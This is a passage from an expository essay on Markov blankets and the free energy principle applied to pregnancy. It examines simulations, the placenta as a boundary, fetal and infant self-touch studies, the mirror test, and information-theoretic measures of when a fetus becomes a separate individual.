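| Sensory | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two zeros represent a blanket. Internal and sensory cells expect nothing from each other, so any influence between them has to pass through active cells. This is stricter than the usual scheme, in which sensory states affect internal states directly.

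Signals fade with distance. If d is the distance between cells i and j, and y is the mixture of chemicals that a cell releases, then cell i detects

sᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ) · yⱼ

added up over all the other cells. As before, each cell has a probability for each type, and the table turns these probabilities into a prediction. With ε for the prediction error and w for the weight the model gives to it, the rules for action are

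change in position = −w · (gradient of s) · ε

change in release = −w · (error in the cell's own signal)

Suppose a cell is almost certainly internal but detects the sensory cells' chemical. It detects more than it predicted, so ε is positive and the cell moves toward lower concentrations of the chemical, away from the sensory cells.

The result was a single internal cell surrounded by a layer of active cells, with sensory cells on the outside. The table doesn't specify the cells' positions or how many of each type there should be. The arrangement follows from the way signals fade with distance, because internal and sensory cells can avoid each other's signals only if they stay apart, and active cells fit between them. The same pattern formed after small random changes to the starting positions.

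If the cells started too far from their final positions, they could fail to form any bounded structure. Small changes to how quickly signals fade, or to how easily cells move, could alter the number of internal cells. Palacios and colleagues describe the starting beliefs as "carefully crafted" and say that their simulations show only the last stage of assembly. They assume that natural selection supplies such beliefs in real organisms.

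The blanket is also only approximate. Under the formula above, a signal falls to 37% of its strength after one unit of distance, 14% after two and 5% after three, but it never reaches zero, so the central cell has a weak direct effect on the outer ones. The simulation also contains nothing except the sixteen cells, so the sensory cells have no outside to sense. The blanket therefore separates the middle of the group from its edge, rather than the group from an environment.

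A second simulation repeated the process one level up, with sixteen groups of sixteen cells. Each cell had beliefs about its role in its group and its group's role among the others. To save computing time, the modellers simulated only one group cell by cell and used averages for the other fifteen. The cells settled their local roles almost immediately. They took longer to agree on their group's role, and at least one cell remained uncertain until the last step. The groups then formed a blanket of their own.

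The modellers assigned every cell to a group before the simulation started. The bird experiments showed that cells in an early embryo have no such assignment. The next table lists what the modellers supplied and what the simulation produced.

| Feature of the result | Eight-cell simulation | Sixteen-cell simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around each cell | Supplied | Supplied |
| Which cells belong to the group | Supplied | Supplied |
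| Possible types of cell | Supplied | Supplied |
| Which types exchange signals | Follows from the target body | Supplied |
| Number of cells of each type | Supplied | Worked out |
| Position of each type | Supplied | Worked out |
| Which cell takes which role | Worked out | Worked out |

Palacios and colleagues suggest that a multicellular organism, unlike a culture of cells, has a blanket around the whole. They also recognize that a blanket can form only in a suitable setting, which they treat as slowly changing, and that this setting depends on a larger one. For a human embryo, the setting is another organism that responds to the embryo.

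### Two systems with a shared blanket

In *Nested selves*, Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues (2024) propose that mother and fetus are two self-organizing systems, one nested within the other, that share Markov blankets. They see a precedent in the early embryo, where interactions between cells determine how many individuals one blastoderm will produce.

They also give the immune system a role that theories of the self usually give to the brain. On their account, the mother's and fetus's immune systems must together manage an exchange of resources and information that lets both organisms keep regulating themselves. Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco (2026), in *The fetus/infant*, take from this work the idea that immune and neural organization together give the fetus a physical basis for distinguishing self from non-self before it can think about either.

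A blanket can be shared because conditional independence is symmetric. If the fetus's state is independent of the mother's given the state of the placenta, then hers is also independent of the fetus's. The same variable can be active for one and sensory for the other. The hormone hCG is an output of the fetus's side and an input to the mother's, while the reverse is true of glucose. For the blankets to be "nested", the rest of the world must also affect the fetus only through the mother's own blanket, which includes her skin, lungs and gut.

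Both conditions could hold whether or not the fetus is part of its mother, because her skin encloses things that are part of her, such as her organs, and things that aren't, such as a swallowed ring. Proponents of the containment and parthood views could therefore accept the same shared and nested blankets.

Biological evidence gives some support to the immune part of the proposal, since cells from the mother help the fetus's immune system tolerate her tissue. But the two systems adjust to each other here because parts of one are working inside the other, which is hard to fit into a theory that starts by dividing them. We could say that the cells crossed the boundary and became part of the fetus's internal state, but then the boundary between the immune systems no longer follows the origin of their cells.

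According to Oxford University Press's teaching supplement, several researchers have reached the more radical conclusion that mother and fetus do not have separate anatomies, immune systems or physiologies. They propose treating the pregnant mammal as a "gravida", a temporary stage of the life cycle in which embryonic and adult parts change each other. A supporter of shared blankets would have to show that dividing the gravida into two systems predicts something that treating it as one does not.

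It is also unclear how far the immune system resembles a brain in the way the theory needs. The brain is thought to dampen the sensations its own actions cause (sensory attenuation). *Immunoceptive inference* raises the question of whether immune responses have a counterpart but does not answer it.

### From the placenta to the skin

Santaguida and colleagues follow the Markov blanket through birth. They mainly study attachment, the bond that leads an infant to seek safety with a caregiver, and aim to trace its origins to pregnancy. They describe mother and fetus as two coupled systems that change together but unequally, because the mother already has a detailed model of the world and the fetus is only beginning to form one. The pair can also count as a third, larger system that acts to keep the relationship stable.

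They propose that during pregnancy the placenta has properties analogous to those of a Markov blanket. It separates the fetus from the mother's body and carries the chemicals through which each affects the other. After birth, the infant's blanket forms again in a new place. The skin and the mother's breast carry touch, smell, warmth and milk to the infant, and the infant acts on her by crying, making other sounds and moving. Counting the mother's breast as part of the infant's boundary is unusual, but it is consistent with Kirchhoff and colleagues' view that an organism's blanket can extend beyond its body.

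The third part of Santaguida and colleagues' account is that the boundaries between the fetus's model of itself and the mother's model are "fuzzy and partially overlapping" before birth and become clearer as the infant's model develops. These boundaries are between two models, whereas the placenta and the skin are surfaces between two bodies, so one kind of boundary could become clearer while the other stayed the same. For example, a child might have intact skin for months before having any clear representation of where its body ends.

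Santaguida and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, with no measurements or simulations, and they say that nobody has yet tested its prenatal parts directly. They suggest tests of learning and attachment, including whether newborns form more reliable expectations if their mothers' behaviour and stress responses were more predictable during pregnancy. A positive result would support their account of prenatal learning, but it would not show that the placenta is a Markov blanket.

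### What the placenta would have to screen off

The definition of a Markov blanket supplies a test that they don't write out. Let F be the state of the fetus, M the state of the mother's body apart from the placenta, and B the state of the placenta, including whatever is passing through it. The placenta is a blanket between mother and fetus if

p(F, M | B) = p(F | B) · p(M | B)

This version can fail for an uninteresting reason. Hormones that crossed an hour ago may still affect the fetus's sleep after they have left the placenta. The mother's present state also depends on what her hormones were doing an hour ago, so it would help to predict the fetus's state even if every influence had gone through the placenta. A fairer test looks one step ahead and takes the fetus's present state into account:

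I(F′; M | F, B) = 0

This is close to Critch's condition of zero infiltration, with the mother as the environment and the placenta as the boundary. The corresponding condition for the fetus's influence on the mother is I(M′; F | M, B) = 0. The genes that mother and fetus share are not a problem here, because F already includes the fetus's genes.

The mother's voice reaches the fetus's ears through her tissues and the surrounding fluid. Suppose that, for given values of F and B, the fetus's heart slows 60% of the time when she is speaking and 20% of the time when she is silent, and that she speaks half the time. Knowing whether she is speaking then provides about 0.12 bits about the fetus's next heartbeats that the placenta does not. These figures are invented, but the real effect isn't zero. Santaguida and colleagues cite an experiment in which fetuses repeatedly heard a melody in the last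 weeks of pregnancy, and their hearts responded markedly to it a month after birth.

Sound also makes the placenta vibrate. If those vibrations recorded the mother's voice perfectly, the leak would be zero, even though the sound reached the fetus's ears by another route. The test measures what the placenta's state reveals about the mother, which can include signals that the placenta doesn't carry to the fetus.

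When the mother stands up or turns over, she moves the fetus, and when the fetus kicks, she feels it through the wall of the womb. Neither effect depends on the placenta, so the condition fails in both directions. The fetus's effect on the mother matters to Santaguida and colleagues' account, since they think a mother's idea of her child begins partly with the movements she feels.

The placenta works better as a boundary for heat, because most of the fetus's surplus heat leaves in the blood that flows through it. The rest passes through the fetus's skin and the amniotic fluid to the wall of the womb. Palacios and colleagues give the heat of warm-blooded animals as an example of an interaction that a physical boundary does not confine.

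**Common causes.** A slammed door can startle both mother and fetus. Her heart rate then helps predict the fetus's, although neither has affected the other. If W is the noise, we can remove this connection by testing I(F′; M | F, B, W). The mother's daily rhythm of sleeping and waking is harder to handle because it reaches the fetus by several routes: her hormones cross the placenta, and the fetus can feel her stillness directly. Santaguida and colleagues suggest that such rhythms are the first regularities a fetus learns.

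The placenta is therefore at best a blanket for the chemical exchange between mother and fetus. Sound, touch and the remaining heat would also arrive through the boundary if B included the fetus's skin and sense organs, and the condition might then hold approximately.

But this repair changes the account of birth. If the skin is already part of the boundary before birth, then at birth the boundary loses the placenta, and the lungs and gut take over its work, but the boundary isn't rebuilt at the skin. The repair also casts doubt on the idea that the division simply sharpens with time. A boundary drawn at the placenta alone becomes leakier, at least to sound, as birth approaches, because the mother's voice makes little difference to the fetus until it can hear.

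### Whether a blanket in a model is an edge in the world

The result of this test depends on which influences we include. Bruineberg and colleagues raise the same problem for the whole theory, as part of their complaint that its users confuse the "map" (a model) with the "territory" (the system itself).

Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation. Particles drift through a fluid and interact at short range, by Newtonian forces and electrochemically, until they gather into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and chose the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states. He then used Pearl's definition to find their blanket. In a picture of the blob, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane.

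Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston had to choose the inside before he could find the blanket, and that a different choice would have produced a different blanket. They also see no justification for leaving the Newtonian forces out of the record of what affects what. Both objections apply to the placenta. A researcher who starts with the fetus as the inside will find a blanket there if they list only chemical exchanges, but not if they include sound and pressure, which are mechanical influences like the ones Friston left out.

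They distinguish two research projects, which correspond to Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses blankets as tools for describing a system. In "inference within a model", the organism itself is the model and its blanket is a real edge. Kirchhoff and colleagues seem to have a real edge in mind when they write that a cell whose blanket deteriorates will cease to exist. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021) are more cautious, at least about what lies outside the blanket, and say we can read the hidden causes in an organism's model as "explanatory fictions".

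Defenders of the theory have replied several times. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, re-examines the two projects from the standpoint of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and need not be literally true. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) argues, as its title suggests, that the accusation is itself a fallacy, and *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) restates the argument. Both papers argue that the free energy principle describes how one thing comes to carry information about another that it is coupled to. The theory would then be about the relation between map and territory, and describing that relation does not confuse the two. The 2024 paper concedes that someone applying the theory could still mistake part of a model for part of the world.

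This answers the charge that the theory has to make the mistake. A particular claim, such as the one about the placenta, still needs a reason for including some influences and leaving out others, and it needs measurements of the ones it includes.

Another exchange concerns systems whose boundaries keep changing. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the free energy principle can't describe them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the logic but rejects the premise, holding that essentially all systems have blankets in the appropriate sense as the number of their dimensions grows. These blankets are "soft", or not completely sealed, and they allow a system such as a candle flame to keep its identity while its matter is replaced. A soft blanket would suit a growing placenta, and it might describe mathematically the "fuzzy" boundary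 that Santaguida and colleagues describe in words.

However, we learn less from finding a Markov blanket as more systems turn out to have one, and researchers already describe many within a single embryo. In *Cognition coming about*, Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to neurons, brain regions and whole networks in the developing brain. In *Minimization of prediction error during cerebral embryogenesis, and the emergence of agency*, Wright and Bourke (2025) propose that connections in the embryo's brain form mirror-image pairs of patterns with a Markov blanket along the line between them, though nobody would count either side as a new individual.

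So a boundary model needs another way to identify the child's Markov blanket. One candidate is Kirchhoff and colleagues' requirement that an autonomous system be able to change its own coupling to its surroundings. To apply it to a fetus, we would need to know what the fetus can sense and which of its sensations it can control.

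## How a fetus and infant come to tell themselves from the world

A fetus feels its own movements, its mother's pulse and the wall of the womb through the same skin, muscles and joints. No single sensation shows whether the fetus caused it. Without some way to tell, a fetus could react to its surroundings but couldn't learn what its own movements do.

A system can have a boundary, control things through it, or represent it. Whether it has a boundary depends on how influence passes in and out. It controls things through the boundary if it adjusts its actions according to how they change what it senses. It represents the boundary if some inner state stands for where its body ends and it can use that state in a new situation, such as using a mirror to find a spot of paint on its own nose. Behaviour is evidence about control and sometimes about representation, but it is little evidence about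 whether a system has a boundary, since a paralysed infant has the same skin and blood supply as an active one.

(Ages before birth are in weeks since the last menstrual period.)

### Two ways to recognize one's own touch

When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it can also send a copy of the command to other brain regions. A region that has learned how the body works can use the copy to predict what the movement will feel like. If s is the sensation that arrives, c is the copy and ŝ(c) is the prediction, then

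remainder = s − ŝ(c)

The smaller the remainder, the more likely it is that the body, rather than something outside it, caused the sensation. In Critch's terms, a system's next perception depends on both its own action and the environment, and the prediction estimates how much comes from the action. Researchers think the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes many of these predictions. They use the same idea to explain why people can't tickle themselves.

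In *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) looked for the brain's prediction of self-touch in 24 adults. Participants tapped a lever just above their left index finger, and a small air-filled membrane pressed that finger at the same moment. In one control condition, the membrane pressed the finger while participants kept still. In the other, participants made the same tap with the lever 25 cm to one side. About 50 milliseconds after the press, the brain's main touch area responded less when participants tapped the lever above the finger than in either control. In the half-second before the press, signals from the cerebellum to that area were stronger with the lever above the finger than with it to one side.

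Participants also judged ordinary self-touch to be weaker than touch from outside. Touch from the misplaced lever didn't feel significantly weaker, even though they had caused it. The brain therefore seems to discount touch that fits the body's position, rather than all touch that a person causes.

The effect is common in adults but doesn't appear in every experiment. *Aging exerts a limited influence on the perception* reports it in 102 of 108 people. A virtual-reality study, *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, found that self-caused sounds seemed weaker but self-caused touches did not.

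A baby can also recognize its own touch without prediction, because when it touches its cheek, it feels the contact in both its hand and its face.

| Event | Command to the arm | Touch felt in the hand | Touch felt in the cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby moves its hand to its cheek | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else moves the baby's hand to its cheek | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else touches the baby's cheek | No | No | Yes |
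| A fetus's hand touches the wall of the womb | Yes | Yes | No |

### How the predictions develop

Most of what researchers know about the origin of these predictions comes from infant rats, whose limbs twitch during active sleep (the infant form of dreaming sleep). Tiriac and Blumberg (2016) found that a relay in the infant rat's brainstem blocks much of the sensation from a forelimb that moves while the rat is awake, but lets the sensation from a twitch through (*Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements*). A twitch is also brief and isolated, so it gives the brain a clear example of a command to move and the sensation that results. Human newborns move in a similar pattern, with many separate limb movements in active sleep and more continuous ones when awake (*Co-developing sleep-wake and sensory foundations for cognition*).

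Richardson, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2025), in *A transient feature of the inferior olive*, tested whether rats need the copied commands to learn to predict. They recorded from the inferior olive, a brainstem structure that sends signals to the cerebellum. On day 12 after birth, many of its cells fired with the rat's own twitches, but only 35% responded when the experimenters moved the limb, and those responded weakly. By day 20, 65% responded to the moved limb, and much more strongly. In other rats, they destroyed the fibres from the olive to the cerebellum. When they did this on day 12, activity in a movement area of the thalamus lagged behind the twitches on day 20 instead of matching them. Doing it on day 19 made little difference. Rats therefore seem to need the copied commands to build the prediction but not to use it, at least for a day. Each group had eight pups, and the tests covered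 only twitches.

These findings make the human experiments harder to interpret. Infant rats damp sensation while they move at least a week before they can predict it accurately, so a baby that responds less to its own touch may just be damping whatever it feels during movement. *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* equates a ten-day-old rat's brain with that of a human baby born at term. If that rough conversion holds for the cerebellum, humans develop accurate prediction mostly after birth.

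### Movement and self-touch before birth

Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020), in *Pregnant Agencies*, describe startles from around week 8 that jerk the whole body and leave the nearly weightless limbs in new positions. The spinal cord produces most of these early movements, because the part of the cortex that controls movement in adults has not yet developed. A hand that drifts against the face gives the fetus its first double touch, in which one part of its body touches another.

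Fetuses often touch their lips, cheeks and ears. They also touch the edge of the area of skin that nerves have reached, and the touching moves outward as the nerves spread. This exploration continues after birth. Infants a few weeks old touch about twenty areas of their bodies with each hand, according to *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self*.

*How to grow a self* asks what a fetus could learn from this if it started with senses but no model of what causes its sensations. At first, everything it felt would be like noise. Double touch would be one of the few reliable patterns, because a particular feeling in the hand regularly comes with a particular feeling in the face. This is a plausible start for a representation of the body, but frequent self-touch doesn't show that the fetus has formed one, because a hand floating close to the face will often touch it anyway. Santaguida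 and colleagues, who use active inference, credit the fetus with only a "proto-model" of itself.

The timing of arm movements might show whether a fetus aims them. In *The Development of Upper Limb Movements* (2013), Zoia, Blason and colleagues filmed the same individuals before birth and up to their first birthday. At 22 weeks, the fetuses moved their hands differently depending on whether the hand ended at the eye or the mouth, and one-month-olds did the same. At two and three months the difference disappeared. If the difference reflects planning, the skill doesn't improve steadily with age, and infants may have to relearn it in air, where fluid no longer supports their arms.

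### Twins who touch each other

In a twin pregnancy, a fetus can also touch another body. Castiello, Becchio and colleagues (2010), in *Wired to Be Social*, filmed five pairs of twins by ultrasound for 20 minutes at 14 weeks and again at 18 weeks. They sorted arm movements by whether the hand ended at the fetus's own face, the wall of the womb or the other twin. Movements that ended at the twin rose from 31 of 330 to 96 of 328. These movements also took longer than the others and slowed down for longer before contact. Adults slow down in this way when they need to be accurate, so Castiello and colleagues conclude that the fetuses were aiming at their twins.

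The increase in contact is weak evidence of aim, because the twins were growing and had less space between them. The slowing is better evidence, but the measurements were rough. The ultrasound took four images a second, the analysis was in two dimensions, and only 58% of the movements were clear enough to use. The statistics also have a problem, because the analysis appears to include durations for all ten fetuses in every category, even though one fetus made no movements toward its twin at 14 weeks and another made none toward its own eyes at either age. A twin's body can also drift or give way when a hand reaches it, which might prolong the end of a movement even if the fetus had no plan.

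Castiello and colleagues present the result as an early form of the social readiness that newborns show when they imitate faces. Whether newborns imitate is now disputed. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of its kind, found that infants were as likely to respond to a gesture with a different one as with the same one. Defenders of newborn imitation reanalysed the data and reported that the infants did copy one gesture, sticking out the tongue.

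### The enactive account of fetal agency

Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher don't think agency has to wait for planned movement. They take an enactive view, on which mind begins with the activity by which a living thing maintains itself and deals with its surroundings. On this view an agent meets three conditions:

- **Individuality.** Its own processes set it apart from its surroundings.
- **Asymmetry.** It regulates at least some of its exchanges with them, so that it isn't just subject to whatever flows in and out.
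- **Normativity.** Its actions succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself, at minimum that of staying alive.

They argue that an embryo first meets these conditions at implantation. By then it has made its outer layer. It releases hCG, which removes substances that would stop it from sticking to the womb, and it rolls along the lining until it finds a receptive place. The lining changes some of its cells in response, and implantation fails if the embryo and the lining don't coordinate in time.

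Movement later adds what Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher call sensorimotor agency, the ability to regulate exchanges by coordinating sensation and action. From about week 10 the fetus makes breathing movements, which control how much fluid leaves its lungs. If the fetus is paralysed, the lungs quickly lose their density. Swallowing helps to regulate the amount of amniotic fluid. Sucking, which appears at 34 to 36 weeks, combines parts of breathing and swallowing. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher point out that these movements are already useful in the womb, though many researchers treat them as practice for life after birth.

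The mother takes part in this development. Her walking and resting rock the fetus, and when she touches her abdomen, the fetus moves its arms, head and mouth more. As it grows, its kicks interrupt her movements, and she shifts position in response. The philosopher Jane Lymer describes this as a negotiation and traces the fetus's first movements to the mother's. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher reply that startles also set the fetus moving, so neither the startles nor the mother's movements come first. They borrow the phrase "not one, not two" to describe mother and fetus, and they call the fetus an agent that is still coming into being.

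The physiology is good evidence that a fetus regulates some of its own conditions. But a bacterium meets the same three criteria for agency, as the account's proponents accept, so the account makes agency begin very early and explains less about what a nervous system adds. It is also hard to show that interaction with the mother makes agency grow. The lambs in artificial wombs kicked and made breathing movements with no mother moving around them, so those movements don't depend on hers, although they might have developed differently without her.

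### Newborns and their own hands

In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) studied the rooting reflex in five newborns and eleven four-week-olds. In this reflex, a baby turns its head toward a touch on the cheek and opens its mouth. The newborns rooted more when an experimenter touched their cheek than when their own hand did, and the four-week-olds did the opposite. Rochat and Hespos conclude that babies can tell the two kinds of touch apart from birth and that the reversal reflects learning and new goals.

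Five newborns is a very small group. A baby's own touch also differs from an experimenter's in ways unrelated to a sense of self, since the baby's arm is moving and the hand may land differently. If newborns damp sensation while they move, as rats do, they would root less to their own touch even without recognizing it as their own. The two age groups also showed opposite differences in their responses to the two kinds of touch, so the idea that the brain weakens self-caused touch can explain only the newborns' responses.

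Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, found the reverse of the newborn pattern they had expected in 27 infants born about ten weeks early on average. The infants made mouth movements, with or without turning their heads, 36% of the time when their own hand touched their face and 25% of the time when a paediatrician's finger did. The rate of the full reflex didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of touch. They suggest that the infants, who were about a month old, had already learned from experience outside the womb, like the four-week-olds studied in 1997. But the size of the preference had no clear relation to the infants' age after birth.

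The paediatrician guided each infant's hand to its mouth, so the infant had little or no motor command of its own from which to predict the touch. The experiment therefore tests double touch, and its result could differ from the 1997 result for that reason alone. The touches also differed physically, since the infant's hand slid from the corner of the lips along the cheek, while the paediatrician's finger only tapped the corner of the mouth. The researchers added ten infants after the first 19 gave a borderline result, and the people scoring the videos weren't blinded to the type of touch. The reported p-value of 0.005 matches a one-sided test, although the effect went against the prediction. A two-sided test gives about 0.009.

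Both studies suggest that young infants respond differently to different patterns of touch. Neither shows that an infant represents one pattern as itself.

### A foot tied to a mobile

By the time infants are three months old, researchers can give them something new to control. In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) placed 16 infants aged three to four months under a mobile and tracked their feet with cameras. In one phase, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor, and harder kicks made the mobile spin faster.

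| Phase | What moves the mobile | Average movement of the foot (metres per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | About 9 |
| Unconnected | The experimenter | 6.1 |
| Connected, first minute | The infant's foot | 6.4 |
| Connected, most active minute | The infant's foot | 10.1 |
| Disconnected | Nothing | 10.3 |

(The baseline figure is an estimate from the 34% fall that Sloan and colleagues report for the next phase.)

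Infants at first moved less when the mobile turned, and often froze, although the traditional account treats the moving mobile as a reward that makes them kick more. Once connected to the mobile, they typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for two or three. Sloan and colleagues argue that the pauses are informative, because an infant who never stopped couldn't rule out that the mobile was moving by itself.

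Some infants' movement then changed suddenly. One boy's rate of movement nearly doubled about 95 seconds after the researchers connected his foot, while another infant was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. Sloan and colleagues interpret the sudden changes as moments of discovery and compare them to phase transitions, such as water freezing. Physical systems usually fluctuate more as they approach such a transition. Some infants' movement also fluctuated more before the change, but other infants' movement, including this boy's, fluctuated less, and the comparison is hard to test if either pattern supports it.

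They also argue that infants kept kicking after the disconnection because they expected the mobile to respond. The baseline weakens this argument, because the mobile was also motionless before the experiment began, and the infants moved only slightly less then. They may have gone back to their usual activity once there was nothing to make them freeze. Reward learning can also explain extra kicking, since animals often try harder for a while when a reward stops.

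Other models produce more kicking without any discovery. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated a "babybot" that moved its connected limb more after detecting only that movement and effect went together. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, describe a system in which limb and mobile come to reinforce each other's rhythm. A later analysis of the experiment, *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment*, used machine learning to identify the phase of the experiment from short samples of movement, and was most accurate with foot movements. This confirms that the connection changed how infants moved, but doesn't establish that they were aware of it, as the title claims.

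### A causal test for agents

Whether the infants had an insight matters less if agency depends on how a system responds when the effects of its actions change. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. Their main example is a mouse, but they wanted a principled way to decide when a model of an AI system should include an agent.

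The mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so it may slip and end up on the wrong side. An experimenter can change how slippery the floor is or where the cheese usually lies, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the mouse changes its habits. If it does, its choice of direction is a decision. The experimenter can also make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position. The ice then stops affecting what the mouse chooses, which shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure that identifies a system's decisions and goals.

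Neither they nor Sloan and colleagues apply the test to infants, but the mobile experiment has nearly the right form. The kick is the action, the ribbon determines what the action does, and the moving mobile takes the place of the cheese. The most useful comparison is between the two phases in which the mobile moved. Infants kicked more when they controlled it than when the experimenter did, as the definition requires. But the phases always came in the same order, so the infants may have got used to the moving mobile and stopped freezing. A better control would show other infants the same mobile movements without letting them cause any.

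An older experiment gives better evidence that infants adapt to what their actions do. In 1978, Carolyn Rovee-Collier and colleagues reported that three-month-olds learned to kick mainly with the leg tied by a ribbon to a mobile, and switched legs when the researchers moved the ribbon to the other one. General excitement or boredom would affect both legs, so neither is likely to explain the switch.

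A simple reward learner would also pass this test, because it changes its behaviour when the results change. The test can therefore show that an infant controls something through its boundary, but not whether the infant understands that it does. The answer also depends on how long we allow for the change. Natural selection would have produced a different rooting reflex if rooting had not led babies to milk, but that is a population adapting over many generations. To count the infant itself as the agent, we have to see it adapt within its own life. The ultrasound studies of fetuses can't show this, because the researchers only watched the movements and never changed their effects.

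### Recognizing oneself in a mirror

In 1972, the psychologist Beulah Amsterdam introduced the best-known test of whether a child represents its own body. An adult secretly puts a spot of colour on the child's face and places the child in front of a mirror. A child who touches the spot on their own face rather than its reflection has connected the image with a body they otherwise know mostly by feel. In Western countries, most children pass between 18 and 24 months, and some a few months earlier. By about two, many also look embarrassed in front of the mirror.

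Children elsewhere often don't pass the mirror test at these ages. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old, and only two touched the mark. Children in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru also passed less often than children in the United States and Canada. A five-year-old who can run and get dressed must know where their body ends, so failing the test doesn't show that a child lacks a representation of their body's boundary. The children may have been unsure what the adults wanted or whether they were allowed to remove the mark.

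How adults treat babies might also affect the age at which children recognize themselves. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* cites studies in which children were more likely to recognize themselves if their mothers responded promptly to their signals and imitated them. A mother who copies her baby's expressions acts something like a mirror, because the baby sees its own movements on her face. But these studies report correlations, and families that differ in how mothers respond also differ in other ways.

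In a 2024 study, Lisa Chinn and colleagues repeatedly put small vibrating buzzers on infants' faces and let the infants reach for them. These infants passed the mirror test about two months earlier than infants without the practice, even though they had practiced only finding places on their own faces by touch and had not used mirrors.

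## Whether separateness comes at a moment or by degrees, and how a theory can measure it

By the age of two, a child has separated from its mother in many respects, some much faster than others. Blood stops flowing through the placenta within minutes of birth, the mother's antibodies take months to disappear from the child's blood, and the child's control over its own limbs improves for years. Anyone applying a boundary model has to decide from this history when a separate system existed, and could do so in at least four ways.

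A theory can set a threshold on some measurable quantity and date the new system from the moment the quantity crosses it. The law does this when it makes people adults at 18, even though most people change little on that day. A theory can instead report only a degree, so that a fetus might be more separate at thirty weeks than at ten. If a single number leaves out too much, the theory can give a profile that rates circulation, breathing, movement and so on individually. It can also let the boundary depend on a purpose or scale. A surgeon about to cut the cord and an immunologist tracing the origin of cells may draw the fetus's boundary in different places without either being wrong.

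| Approach | What it might report about a fetus late in pregnancy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not yet separate | Someone has to choose the limit |
| Single degree | 60% separate | One number can combine things that move in opposite directions |
| Profile | High for regulating its own blood sugar, zero for breathing air | Two profiles may have no order between them |
| Relative division | One system for some purposes, two for others | Someone has to say which purposes count |

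These approaches depend on one another. Setting a threshold requires a measure of degree, and calculating that degree requires first dividing the world into a system and its surroundings.

### How far the date depends on the limit

An invented example shows when the choice of a limit matters. Suppose that one number describes the state of the mother's body, another describes what the fetus does next, and the two follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two variables). Infiltration, Critch's measure of influence that bypasses the passive boundary, is then

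infiltration = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits

Here ρ is the partial correlation between the two numbers, which measures how closely they vary together after we account for what the fetus's own state and boundary already predict. When ρ is 0, the mother's state adds nothing to the prediction.

Suppose ρ falls at a steady rate from 0.9 at fertilization to 0.1 at birth, 266 days later. Infiltration then falls from 1.2 bits to 0.007 bits. If the fetus counts as separate once infiltration is below 0.5 bits, it becomes separate on day 64, 24% of the way through the pregnancy. If the threshold is 0.05 bits, it becomes separate on day 213, 80% of the way through. The choice of threshold shifts the date by 21 weeks, even though the measurements are the same.

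If ρ instead stays at 0.9 until 49% of the pregnancy has passed and drops to 0.1 by 51%, the same two people differ by three days.

| Limit on infiltration | Value of ρ at the limit | Date with the slow fall | Date with the steep fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 0.71 | Day 64 (24%) | Day 132 (49.5%) |
| 0.2 bits | 0.49 | Day 136 (51%) | Day 133 (50.0%) |
| 0.05 bits | 0.26 | Day 213 (80%) | Day 135 (50.6%) |

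A transition is sharp, in this sense, when its date hardly depends on the limit chosen. The gap between two dates equals the gap between the two values of ρ divided by the speed at which ρ falls, so a faster fall brings the dates closer together. Sharpness also depends on the timescale, since three days is short for a pregnancy but long for a dividing cell. A claim of sharpness must also state the range of limits it covers, because in this example the fetus meets any limit above 1.2 bits from the start and never meets one below 0.007.

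Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, studies separation in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. Two regions count as separate individuals if someone could change the contents of one and leave almost no information about the change in the other. A threshold in bits sets how much information is allowed. At each threshold, a split has a definite time, and the range of thresholds over which it persists measures how robust it is.

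Under one rule, a cell switches on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on at the previous step. Doubrovinski proves that a pattern in a square q cells wide splits into four separate individuals within q steps, and that the split holds across a range of thresholds that grows roughly as q². The range grows because a larger pattern holds more information.

A child's blood flow through the placenta ends sharply in this way, because nearly any threshold for counting it as stopped is crossed within the same few minutes. The mother's antibodies fade from the child so slowly that halving the threshold for counting them as gone delays the date by three to four weeks.

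### One number for individuality

The example relied on the assumption that infiltration is the right thing to measure. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different measure, which needs no membrane or other visible surface. It defines an individual as whatever carries information from its own past into its own future. Some things do this more than others, so individuality is a matter of degree.

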